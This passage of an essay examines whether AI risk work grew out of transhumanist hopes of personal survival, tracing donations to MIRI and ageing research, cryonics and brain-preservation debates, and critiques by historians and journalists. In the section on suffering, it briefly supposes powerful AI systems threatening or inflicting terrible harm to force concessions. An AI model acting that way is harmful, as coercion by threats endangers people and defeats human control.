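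Ageing was also less neglected than AI risk. The US National Institutes of Health reported spending $2.7 billion on ageing research in 2015, although its budget request listed only $177 million for the biology of ageing. Foundations and nonprofits spent about $80 million a year on ageing, and investors had put about $1 billion into companies in the field. Karnofsky had found only a few organisations working on AI risk.

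Even so, Open Philanthropy funded both. Its *UC Berkeley — Aging Research (Irina Conboy)* (2017) announced $5 million over five years for a laboratory studying the basic biology of ageing. That was more than the $3,750,000 grant in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, which Beckstead investigated. Conboy's laboratory received another $304,000 in 2019 and $3,042,600 in 2023. Open Philanthropy justified the first grant by the number of people who might be spared cancer, diabetes or dementia, and did not promise immortality.

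| Donor | To MIRI | To research on ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel and his foundation | $1,627,000 | $500,000 and up to $3 million in matching money, pledged in 2006; $1 million reported in 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | $8,346,600 to Conboy's laboratory |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | $5,411,216 | $2.4 million to SENS in 2017 |

(MIRI's totals include matching funds that a gift attracted. The table leaves out other recipients and anonymous donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* mentions two anonymous investors in Ethereum who each gave at least $500,000.)

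SENS itself got nothing from this turn to ageing. In *Why SENS makes sense*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emanuele Ascani objected that Open Philanthropy had dismissed SENS for a claim it did not make. De Grey's plan is meant to repair enough damage to keep people alive while researchers work on whatever goes wrong next. If medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, they reach what supporters call longevity escape velocity and need never die of ageing. Open Philanthropy's forecast implies that this is very unlikely before 2067 without a breakthrough such as advanced AI, however the claim is worded.

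### Charity or personal spending?

Effective altruists also argued about whether donors should pay to extend lives. In one forum thread, the sharpest objection to cryonics came from a participant who had never met anyone who defended it as charity and then bought it for someone else. If a cryonics contract were one of the best ways to help the world, the participant argued, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the best person to preserve to always be oneself. Others answered that donors had paid to preserve Kim Suozzi, a young woman who died of brain cancer, and that some cryonicists gave to research that would not benefit them. But both examples are gifts to other people or to science, so they hardly support counting one's own contract as a donation.

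Another participant compared cryonics with malaria nets, which bought an extra year of life for less than $100. Preserving a head cost about $80,000, so a contract would need something like a 10% chance of giving its owner 8,000 more years to match the nets. He concluded that cryonics belonged in the same budget as housing, ice cream and travel. Another person pointed out that a gym membership may help its owner do good for longer, but nobody deducts it from their charitable giving. Most of the cryonicists were happy to treat cryonics as personal spending, since few had claimed to be paying for it out of their charity budget.

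Ageing research is harder to dismiss in this way, because a cure would help everybody. Its critics said altruists could leave it to rich people who did not want to die. Ascani replied that leaving it to them had already failed. SENS took in less than $2 million a year until 2016, apart from de Grey's inheritance, about $13 million of which arrived in 2012. De Grey wanted $50 million to $100 million a year. One economic reason for such a shortfall is that billions of people share the benefit of research that one person pays for, so a purely selfish donor would rather somebody else paid.

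But longevity research as a whole gained a great deal of money in these years, though little of it came from effective altruists. Investors evidently preferred companies they could own. Google's ageing company, Calico, had $500 million in disclosed funding by the time of Open Philanthropy's assessment, and another company, Altos Labs, launched with $3 billion in 2022.

Estimates of what a donation to ageing research achieves differ too widely to be much use. De Grey guessed in 2018 that $1 billion would bring the defeat of ageing forward by ten years and save perhaps 400 million lives, or $2.50 per life. *Tentative thoughts on the SENS Foundation* cites a more cautious figure of about $50 per year of healthy life. In 2026, *Why effective altruists ought to consider donating to hasten the defeat of human aging* argued that a $5,500 donation could compete with malaria nets if it brought the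 cure forward by just one second, because ageing kills more than one person a second. At that rate, a whole year would cost $173 billion, over 1,700 times what de Grey's guess implies. The essay treats it as obvious that this much money would bring the cure forward by a year, which may be true, but nobody has a good way to check.

One forum participant attributed the lack of interest in life extension to the unusual combination of views it requires. A supporter must reject the common view that ageing is natural, but still care mainly about human beings and the near future. The participant argued that people willing to question the common view of ageing usually question the focus on humans and the near future too, and move on to animal welfare or existential risk.

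### The proposal to preserve brains

In March 2022 Andy McKenzie asked effective altruists to treat brain preservation as a separate cause. *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* considers only whether to pay for other people's preservation, not whether readers should sign up themselves, which avoids the objection about coincidence. It assumes that a procedure costs $10,000 and that a revived person would enjoy 10,000 good years. With a 1% chance of success, each expected year of life would cost $100, about the same as a year gained through malaria nets.

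He guessed that fewer than ten people worldwide worked full-time on the research and fewer than fifty on preserving patients. For comparison, Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that AI safety employed about 1,100 people.

Readers immediately raised the moral problem that a society able to revive the dead could presumably create new people instead. If it had room for only a limited number of people, each revived person would take someone else's place, which makes revival worth little on an impersonal view. McKenzie thought it matters that a particular person does not want to die and that others would miss them, and he found it hard even to take the idea of replacing people seriously.

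Even on a person-affecting view, McKenzie's proposal compared poorly with AI work. One reader supposed that $100 million to $1 billion would lower extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, which would save 800,000 living people in expectation, at $125 to $1,250 each. McKenzie agreed that such an opportunity, if anyone could find it, would be a better use of the next dollar. A former neuroscientist hoped to preserve their own brain and those of their family, but did not encourage donations because they thought existential risk mattered so much more. Vassar had also combined a private wish to survive with this public priority.

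A second proposal that year, *Human engram preservation*, was addressed to Open Philanthropy itself. It claimed that preservation would have a wider benefit, because people who expected to be alive in the future would plan for it.

McKenzie tried again in 2024, when he worked for an Oregon preservation company, which he disclosed. *Questioning assumptions* proposed fixing brains chemically and storing them in liquid for about $1,500, including an allowance for revival. If that has a 50% chance of working, it costs $3,000 per life saved, the same as a malaria charity. At the 10% chance that LessWrong readers typically give cryonics, it costs $15,000. These figures count a revived person as one life saved. If each revival instead counts as 10,000 years of life, as McKenzie counted it in 2022, the cost at 10% falls to $1.50 per expected year, far below that of malaria nets. The case therefore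 depends almost entirely on whether a year added to one very long life should count as much as a year of a child's life.

### Suffering and digital minds

Impartial concern also created jobs that the Extropians had hardly imagined. In 2013 Brian Tomasik and other effective altruists started the Foundational Research Institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its staff study s-risks, futures with suffering on a vastly greater scale than any so far. One concern is that powerful AI systems in conflict might threaten or carry out terrible harm to force concessions. In 2020 two researchers founded the Center for Reducing Suffering to work on related questions. In the same circle, Tomasik gave MIRI $26,010, and Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that collected money from poker players, gave it $204,167.

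Others work on the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulations that might be able to feel. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues, argued that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise matter morally in the near future. Long's organisation, Eleos AI Research, works on this full-time. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish, another contributor to the paper, to study the welfare of its models.

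Somebody who only wants to live through the singularity has little reason to fund this work. If AI cures ageing and leaves him in peace, he has what he wanted, even if trillions of simulated minds suffer elsewhere. The chance that he will be one of the victims gives him some reason to donate, but an impartial donor counts every victim and so has a far stronger reason when there are a trillion of them.

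He does have one selfish reason to care about digital minds, because anyone who hopes to be uploaded expects to become one and would want laws against copying, deleting or tormenting them. That would lead him to defend human uploads, but probably not other programs that might suffer, such as a customer service program. Fear of a bad future might also put him off cryonics. McKenzie argued that preserved brains would not add to s-risks, because a malevolent AI could simulate minds without them. One of his readers was less sure, and worried that having many preserved people waiting to be uploaded would give society a reason to rush the technology before considering its dangers.

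### Longer life and the AI companies

While charities debated whether to fund work on extending life, heads of AI companies said AI might do it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggested that powerful AI might compress fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five to ten. He thought this could double the human lifespan to about 150, which he considered in keeping with the near doubling of life expectancy in the twentieth century. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the earlier gain came from saving children, which cannot be repeated. He also suggested that people who reached 150 might survive until further cures let them live as long as they wanted, although he warned that biology might not allow it.

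Amodei's view is compatible with Beckstead's forecast, which does not apply if AI transforms science. They expected different things from AI, and Amodei wrote seven years later, when AI was advancing much faster.

Amodei's essay is about everyone's health, and his company sells the technology. A 2025 profile by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz gives more personal evidence. Amodei's father died in 2006 after a long illness, and Amodei then moved from physics to biology. A few years after the death, a new treatment made the disease much easier to survive. Amodei cited his father's death and the later treatment when he explained why he resented being called a doomer. His account is consistent with a wish to spare other families the same loss, and nothing in it suggests that he works on AI to save himself.

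In 2023 Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had invested $180 million of his own money in Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. That is about 110 times what the Thiel Foundation gave MIRI, though Altman's money was an investment rather than a donation. OpenAI has since built a model to help Retro redesign proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells.

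Regalado had also reported, in 2018, that Altman was one of 25 people who had paid a $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list of Nectome, the brain preservation company. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," Altman told him. This expresses a personal hope as clearly as any statement from the Extropians. But the deposit was refundable, and Altman was running Y Combinator, which had backed Nectome, so he may have paid partly to support a young company. Neither report says that he went into AI to survive.

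### Why the money moved

The sources of funding for AI risk work changed mostly because new donors arrived. Thiel stopped giving to MIRI, and Open Philanthropy and Buterin gave far more. This could have happened without anyone changing their views.

Karnofsky's case is the best test of whether values changed, because he first refused to recommend the Institute and later directed large sums to the same cause. In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that he definitely valued future generations and that lowering the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of money, but that he hadn't found a project he believed would do it. It bothered him that the arguments for existential risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people asking for money. Beckstead, arguing with him there, noted that a reduction of that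 size would save 70 million people in expectation even if one counted only those already alive. Seven years later both men were giving money to AI risk work, Karnofsky because he now thought that AI might come soon and that researchers had something useful to do. Tractability and the growth of AI explain his change better than any new concern for future generations.

A selfish donor would have had the same reasons to switch from ageing to AI. A forty-year-old who believed Beckstead's forecast in 2017 would be about ninety before he was likely to gain 25 extra years from advances in biology. AI was therefore his best hope of a much longer life, and he would want it to be safe. This makes the movement of money from ageing to AI poor evidence that people stopped wanting to live forever. Spending on s-risks and digital minds is much better evidence of impartial motives, but these fields remain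 small.

Cryptocurrency donors continued to combine interests in life extension, cryonics and AI risk. BreakerMag's *The Bitcoiners Who Want to Defeat Death* (2018) counted more than $6.5 million in cryptocurrency gifts to SENS in about a year. The investor Brad Armstrong gave Alcor $5 million for research in memory of Hal Finney, an Extropian and early bitcoin user whom Alcor had frozen. Buterin came to admire de Grey as a teenager after reading his book *Ending Aging*. He has given MIRI more than twice what he gave SENS in 2017, and he still supports longevity research.

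## How historians, anthropologists and critics explain the change

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier explains the change mainly as a change of politics. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, took her title from the web pages that Yudkowsky announced in 1996. She examined mostly American writings on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence from the 1960s onwards, and read them as attempts to imagine an unprecedented future without giving up liberal ideas. She found three pictures of how humanity might give way to something more capable:

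- *Promethean:* free individuals remake themselves with technology.
- *Spontaneous:* nobody plans the future, because markets organise knowledge better than planners can.
- *Scalar:* people choose the future rationally, by adding up individual interests over a very long time.

Personal survival matters much more in some of these pictures than in others. More's call for an unlimited lifespan fits the Promethean picture, because someone who wants to remake himself has to be alive to do it. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* fits the scalar picture, and his own life is one of the trillions at stake in its argument.

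Taillandier's other essay of that year, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, compares libertarian, liberal and conservative visions. Libertarians hoped for revolutionary change, and liberals for gradual improvement through the ethical use of technology. The conservative vision is about reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation last. ("Conservative" here means wanting to preserve something, and has little to do with political parties.)

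### Why fear of extinction favoured government

Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024) traces this shift through More and Bostrom, using published writings and the Extropians' mailing-list archive. More called his creed "a micro-politics, a politics of individual behaviour". He rejected every formal political organisation, even libertarian parties, and expected outer space to offer more room for utopias than Earth. In 1998 Bostrom and other Extropians founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism respectable in universities and open it to non-libertarians.

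Bostrom saw existential risk as a reason for more government. People usually learn to manage dangerous technologies through trial and error, but nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone. Markets don't help much either, because companies earn little by making extinction less likely in the distant future. Bostrom therefore wanted states to cooperate, and in 2002 he argued that the need to prevent humanity's destruction could override national sovereignty. He later imagined a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, which might be an AI.

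This happened about ten years before effective altruists entered AI risk work in large numbers, so they can't have been the original cause. The argument for caution on behalf of future people came from inside transhumanism, and effective altruists took it up later.

However, a change in someone's political arguments is weak evidence about what he wants for himself. Bostrom could give up More's politics and still share his hope of a very long life. In the year he helped found the Association, Bostrom told the Extropians that he wanted superintelligence designed to let living people survive, and by 2013 he had arranged his own cryonic preservation.

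### A secular answer to death

Abou Farman's book *On Not Dying* (2020) draws on fieldwork among cryonicists and other immortalists, who hope to live indefinitely through technology. He treats their hope as a secular answer to mortality. A secular person doesn't expect an afterlife and may believe that the universe has no purpose, but lives in a society that prolongs life whenever it can. Immortalists try to prolong life much further than most people do. In his encyclopedia survey, Farman objects to other scholars' description of immortalists as religious believers in disguise, because it overlooks what is new about their practices and their ideas of what a person is.

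Farman connects the hope of immortality to AI through the belief that a mind is a pattern of information. The belief owes much to cybernetics, a post-war science that described both animals and machines as systems that adjust themselves in response to signals, as a thermostat does. If a mind is a pattern of information, it might survive in a frozen brain, a scanner might copy it into a computer, and a computer might have a mind that was never human. People could therefore move from cryonics to AI without changing their view of what a person is.

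Farman argues that transhumanists came to value this kind of intelligence above human beings. His best evidence is Bostrom's early list of existential risks, which includes a future in which humanity survives but never develops into "posthumanity". Most people wouldn't call that a catastrophe. Farman's account also fits Yudkowsky's views in 1998, when he was ready to let a superintelligence kill him and his family if that turned out to be right. It fits his later views poorly, because he mourned his brother and wanted to keep particular people alive.

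The anthropologist Anya Bernstein, whose work Farman summarises, found that Russian transhumanists tend to be less individualistic than Americans and care more about kin. Like the Americans, they seek life beyond death while worrying constantly about the end of the world. If people can have both concerns at once, then one didn't have to replace the other in California or Oxford.

Farman's fieldwork is good evidence of what immortalists believe. But a researcher who starts with cryonicists will meet people who hope to live for centuries, and may never meet an AI risk worker who has not thought about cryonics.

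### The case that little has changed

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, thinks the goals stayed the same while their justification changed. Gleiberman (2023) explains in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* that she followed the effective altruism movement online for four years without taking part, collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. She decided against interviews because the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, advises members to consult it before they speak to journalists. She expected members to be more candid when writing to one another.

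Gleiberman (2023) argues in *Effective Altruism* that by the late 1990s the Extropians' libertarian politics and boundless optimism were putting people off. In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly shared. He expected this to win them public support.

Transhumanists had also begun to present their projects as charity, a practice Gleiberman calls "transhumanitarianism". In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. De Grey argued in 2006 that people would save more lives by helping to cure ageing than in any other way. Others emphasised the dangers of new technologies and offered to make them safe.

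Gleiberman considers the appeal to safety the more effective of the two, and explains it as "inoculation", or admitting a project's faults to protect it from stronger attacks. People who warn that AI could kill everyone can hardly be accused of naive optimism. If they add that superintelligence is coming anyway, they avoid the question of whether to build it at all and leave only a choice between a safe version and an unsafe one. Gleiberman also calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, because newcomers hear about malaria nets while committed members hear about AI.

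She supports this with statements such as one from Soares in 2018, that never building human-level AI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. She also cites Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI, to Conboy's ageing laboratory, and to an MIT group that maps brains, which received $2,970,000 for work she describes as the first step towards digital minds. Open Philanthropy also supported the AI researcher Pieter Abbeel on safety grounds, and he later co-founded a company whose robots replace warehouse workers.

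Gleiberman has good documentary evidence for the change in language. Writers who used to speak of the singularity now prefer "artificial general intelligence", and "AI safety" has largely replaced "Friendly AI". Hughes's advice was openly tactical, but he may also have meant it, since he belonged to the movement's left and had long opposed its libertarians.

Gleiberman's "Trojan horse" claim is an inference about intentions, and the evidence for it is weaker. A Trojan horse has to hide something, but Gleiberman says the AI agenda was "hidden in plain sight". She also grants that many effective altruists don't fully recognise that they are promoting these technologies, in which case they are not deceiving anyone. Her idea of inoculation also makes the theory very hard to refute, because she counts both hopes for AI and warnings about it as transhumanism.

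The grants have the same problem. Brain mapping could help people with brain diseases as well as people who want to upload themselves. Abbeel's robots are a good example of safety money helping to build commercial technology, but they have nothing to do with living forever.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares demanded that governments stop the development of superintelligence, which is difficult to describe as promoting it. But Soares's earlier statement suggests he would like somebody to build it eventually. Gleiberman's claim therefore holds only in a weaker form: several leading figures still want what the transhumanists wanted, but some are willing to wait much longer for it.

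### One family of ideas

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI systems, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (here, the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres was using it publicly by 2023, and their joint paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, followed in 2024. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they helped start the race to build human-level AI.

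The movements share people. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and More as members of one early mailing list. It estimates that the list had about 100 members, far fewer than McClellan counted, but either number is small enough for regular contributors to have known one another's views.

Torres also argues from the definition of existential risk, claiming in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, a conversation with Sirius, that the term originally meant anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. This fairly describes one half of Bostrom's idea, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. That half depends on a view of what the potential is, and for Bostrom it included becoming posthuman. The other half is extinction, which people can work to prevent without accepting the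 half about potential or even having heard of it.

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, gives the fear of death more weight. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes the technology industry's visions of the future as a promise of salvation, in which people will overcome every limit, including death. He thinks most of humanity's greatest problems are social and that technology can't solve them. He also writes of Silicon Valley's leaders and "their kept futurists", thinkers who live on the leaders' money.

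Fear of death could plausibly explain Thiel's gifts to ageing research or Altman's place on Nectome's waiting list. It is a much less plausible motive for someone who started by donating to malaria charities and has never wanted to live to 1,000. Becker can document what the industry promises and whom it pays, but the motive he assigns to believers is his interpretation.

### What shared ancestry proves

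*The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković 2026) is a furious reply to Becker. Milan Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade who edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom in 2008, so he is defending a field he helped to build. He argues that nobody can have any kind of future, including the one Becker wants, unless humanity survives. This is a good answer to the suggestion that preventing extinction is a specifically transhumanist aim, but it doesn't explain why the people in the field took up that aim.

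Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while wanting regulation to stop companies from building it. The two positions needn't conflict, because a company can do plenty of damage while pursuing something impossible. Ćirković is more convincing on the "kept futurists", where he points out that Becker himself had a grant from a foundation built on a rich man's fortune. If that grant doesn't discredit Becker's opinions, a donation from Thiel or Moskovitz doesn't automatically discredit anyone else's.

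The intellectual ancestry of AI risk work is also too broad to establish a motive. Philosophy for Life's list includes inventors of cryptocurrency and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who took the group's ideas in quite different directions. Bell and Taillandier begin their history with British scientists of the 1920s who wanted to redesign human biology and abolish capitalism. Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought* goes back to Benjamin Franklin, who wished for a form of suspended animation, and to the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected that people would one day die only from accidents or very gradual decline. These histories show where a person could have found an idea, but someone who learns from Bostrom that AI is dangerous may have no interest in what he hopes for.

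Many people also joined for other reasons. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that new effective altruists tended to start with global poverty or animal suffering and were often persuaded later about existential risk. Gleiberman correctly quotes him as evidence that AI was on the movement's agenda from the beginning. But MacAskill's account also means that many recruits arrived concerned about strangers or animals, with no evident wish to live through a singularity. Even if their recruiters were transhumanists, the recruits would not have acquired the same motives just by accepting their arguments.

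Effective altruism's founders are a harder case. Ord worked on global poverty before he wrote about AI, but in 2006, three years before he founded Giving What We Can, he and Bostrom published a philosophy paper defending efforts to make people more intelligent. They argued that anyone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence should explain why the present level is best, or admit to a bias in favour of the status quo. Gleiberman is right that one of effective altruism's founders had worked on transhumanist questions early on. That doesn't make Ord's concern for the poor a pretence, since a person can care about global poverty and also support making people more intelligent.

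### What insiders told interviewers

For *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) used interviews, a method Gleiberman had decided against. One of their studies consisted of 46 interviews in California and England between 2016 and 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism. They added 15 interviews on AI safety.

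A researcher at Bostrom's institute called effective altruism "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". This is the most direct support for the continuity argument from an insider. But transhumanism was stronger at the institute than elsewhere in effective altruism, and the remark was about the ambition to reshape the long-term future, which a person can have without expecting to live to see any of it.

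Others described a divided movement. A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought that the leaders' interest in existential risk might seem out of touch to other members. A fellow of Bostrom's institute said that enormous estimates of future welfare had weakened the case for malaria and deworming charities, and hoped that this was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Another interviewee's account suggests that several groups came together, rather than that one group changed its name. This interviewee recalled that hedge fund employees had started GiveWell, philosophers had started Giving What We Can, and Yudkowsky had left school early, so everybody was self-taught.

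Taillandier and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey in which 46% of effective altruists were vegan. This doesn't show that they came from animal charities, but it suggests a concern for others that one would not expect from the Extropians' manifesto. They conclude that the movement's priorities changed through disputes about whose welfare matters and how to improve it, not through a hidden plan or a steady widening of sympathy from people to animals to future generations.

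Their interviews are better evidence of disagreement than of private motives. The remarks they quote are mostly about how to choose causes and how far to trust the numbers, and people can discuss both without saying whether they hope to live forever.

### The complaint that hope turned into fear

Some people who shared the old hopes think the AI risk community really has abandoned those hopes. Peter Thiel has complained in public talks that the circle he used to fund went from transhumanists to Luddites. He is a useful witness because he knew some of these people when they still wanted technology to advance quickly. But he also invests in technology companies and dislikes regulation, so he has other reasons to want less caution.

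More made a related case in a 2023 essay that set "existential opportunity" against existential risk. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objected that More had implied only two choices, stopping advanced AI out of fear or hurrying to obtain its benefits. Wood was right to object. Bostrom had already described another choice to the Extropians in 1998, when he argued for a short delay so that more people would live to enjoy the result.

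Hanson objected on different grounds in a 2023 essay that Ćirković quotes with approval. He argued that human-level AIs would be our descendants rather than competing aliens, and that natural selection doesn't favour people who fight their descendants for being strange. Even if that is true, it isn't clear why anyone should want what natural selection favours. And a person who wants to live for a thousand years will find little comfort in being killed by descendants rather than aliens. Hanson has had a cryonics contract for decades, so his tolerance of strange successors is unlikely to come from indifference to his own life.

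Ćirković himself describes much of the fear of AI as "very dangerous crying wolf", which is hard to reconcile with Gleiberman's theory. If warnings about AI were mainly a way to protect transhumanism from criticism, committed transhumanists would probably welcome them, or at least see through them. Thiel, More and Ćirković instead treat the warnings as sincere and mistaken. Such a tactic could fool other transhumanists too, but the simpler explanation is that transhumanists disagree about the danger.

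Thiel's complaint is also only partly right. Yudkowsky did stop wanting to hurry, but he still recommends cryonics and hates death as much as ever. He changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do to the people alive when it is built. Most outside accounts give too little weight to the possibility of such a change in belief, and instead explain the shift by a new motive or a new vocabulary. A person with the same motive will act quite differently once he expects AI to kill him instead of saving him.

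### How one could tell

If people changed their public language but not their motives, they should still talk about surviving the singularity in private. Gleiberman's collection includes texts from 1996 to 2023, some meant for the public and others for members, so a researcher could compare what each author wrote for the two audiences. Forum posts are not really private, though, and an author who knows that outsiders read them may be careful there too.

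Interviews would be more useful if they began when people first took an interest in AI risk, before they learned which reasons their colleagues admire. Interviewers could ask the same questions again every few years. That would make it easy to tell who had wanted a very long life all along and who had joined to help the poor and only later began to hope for one.

A serious illness would be a more revealing test of a researcher's motives. Suppose she learns she has five years to live and expects superintelligence in eight. If she works mainly for her own survival, she now has a strong reason to want it sooner, even at greater risk to everyone else, whereas if she works mainly for future generations, the diagnosis shouldn't change how fast she thinks AI should be developed. An interviewer would have to ask how dangerous she thought AI was before and after the diagnosis, because if she had also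 become more afraid of it, she might still want to slow it down despite wanting to live.
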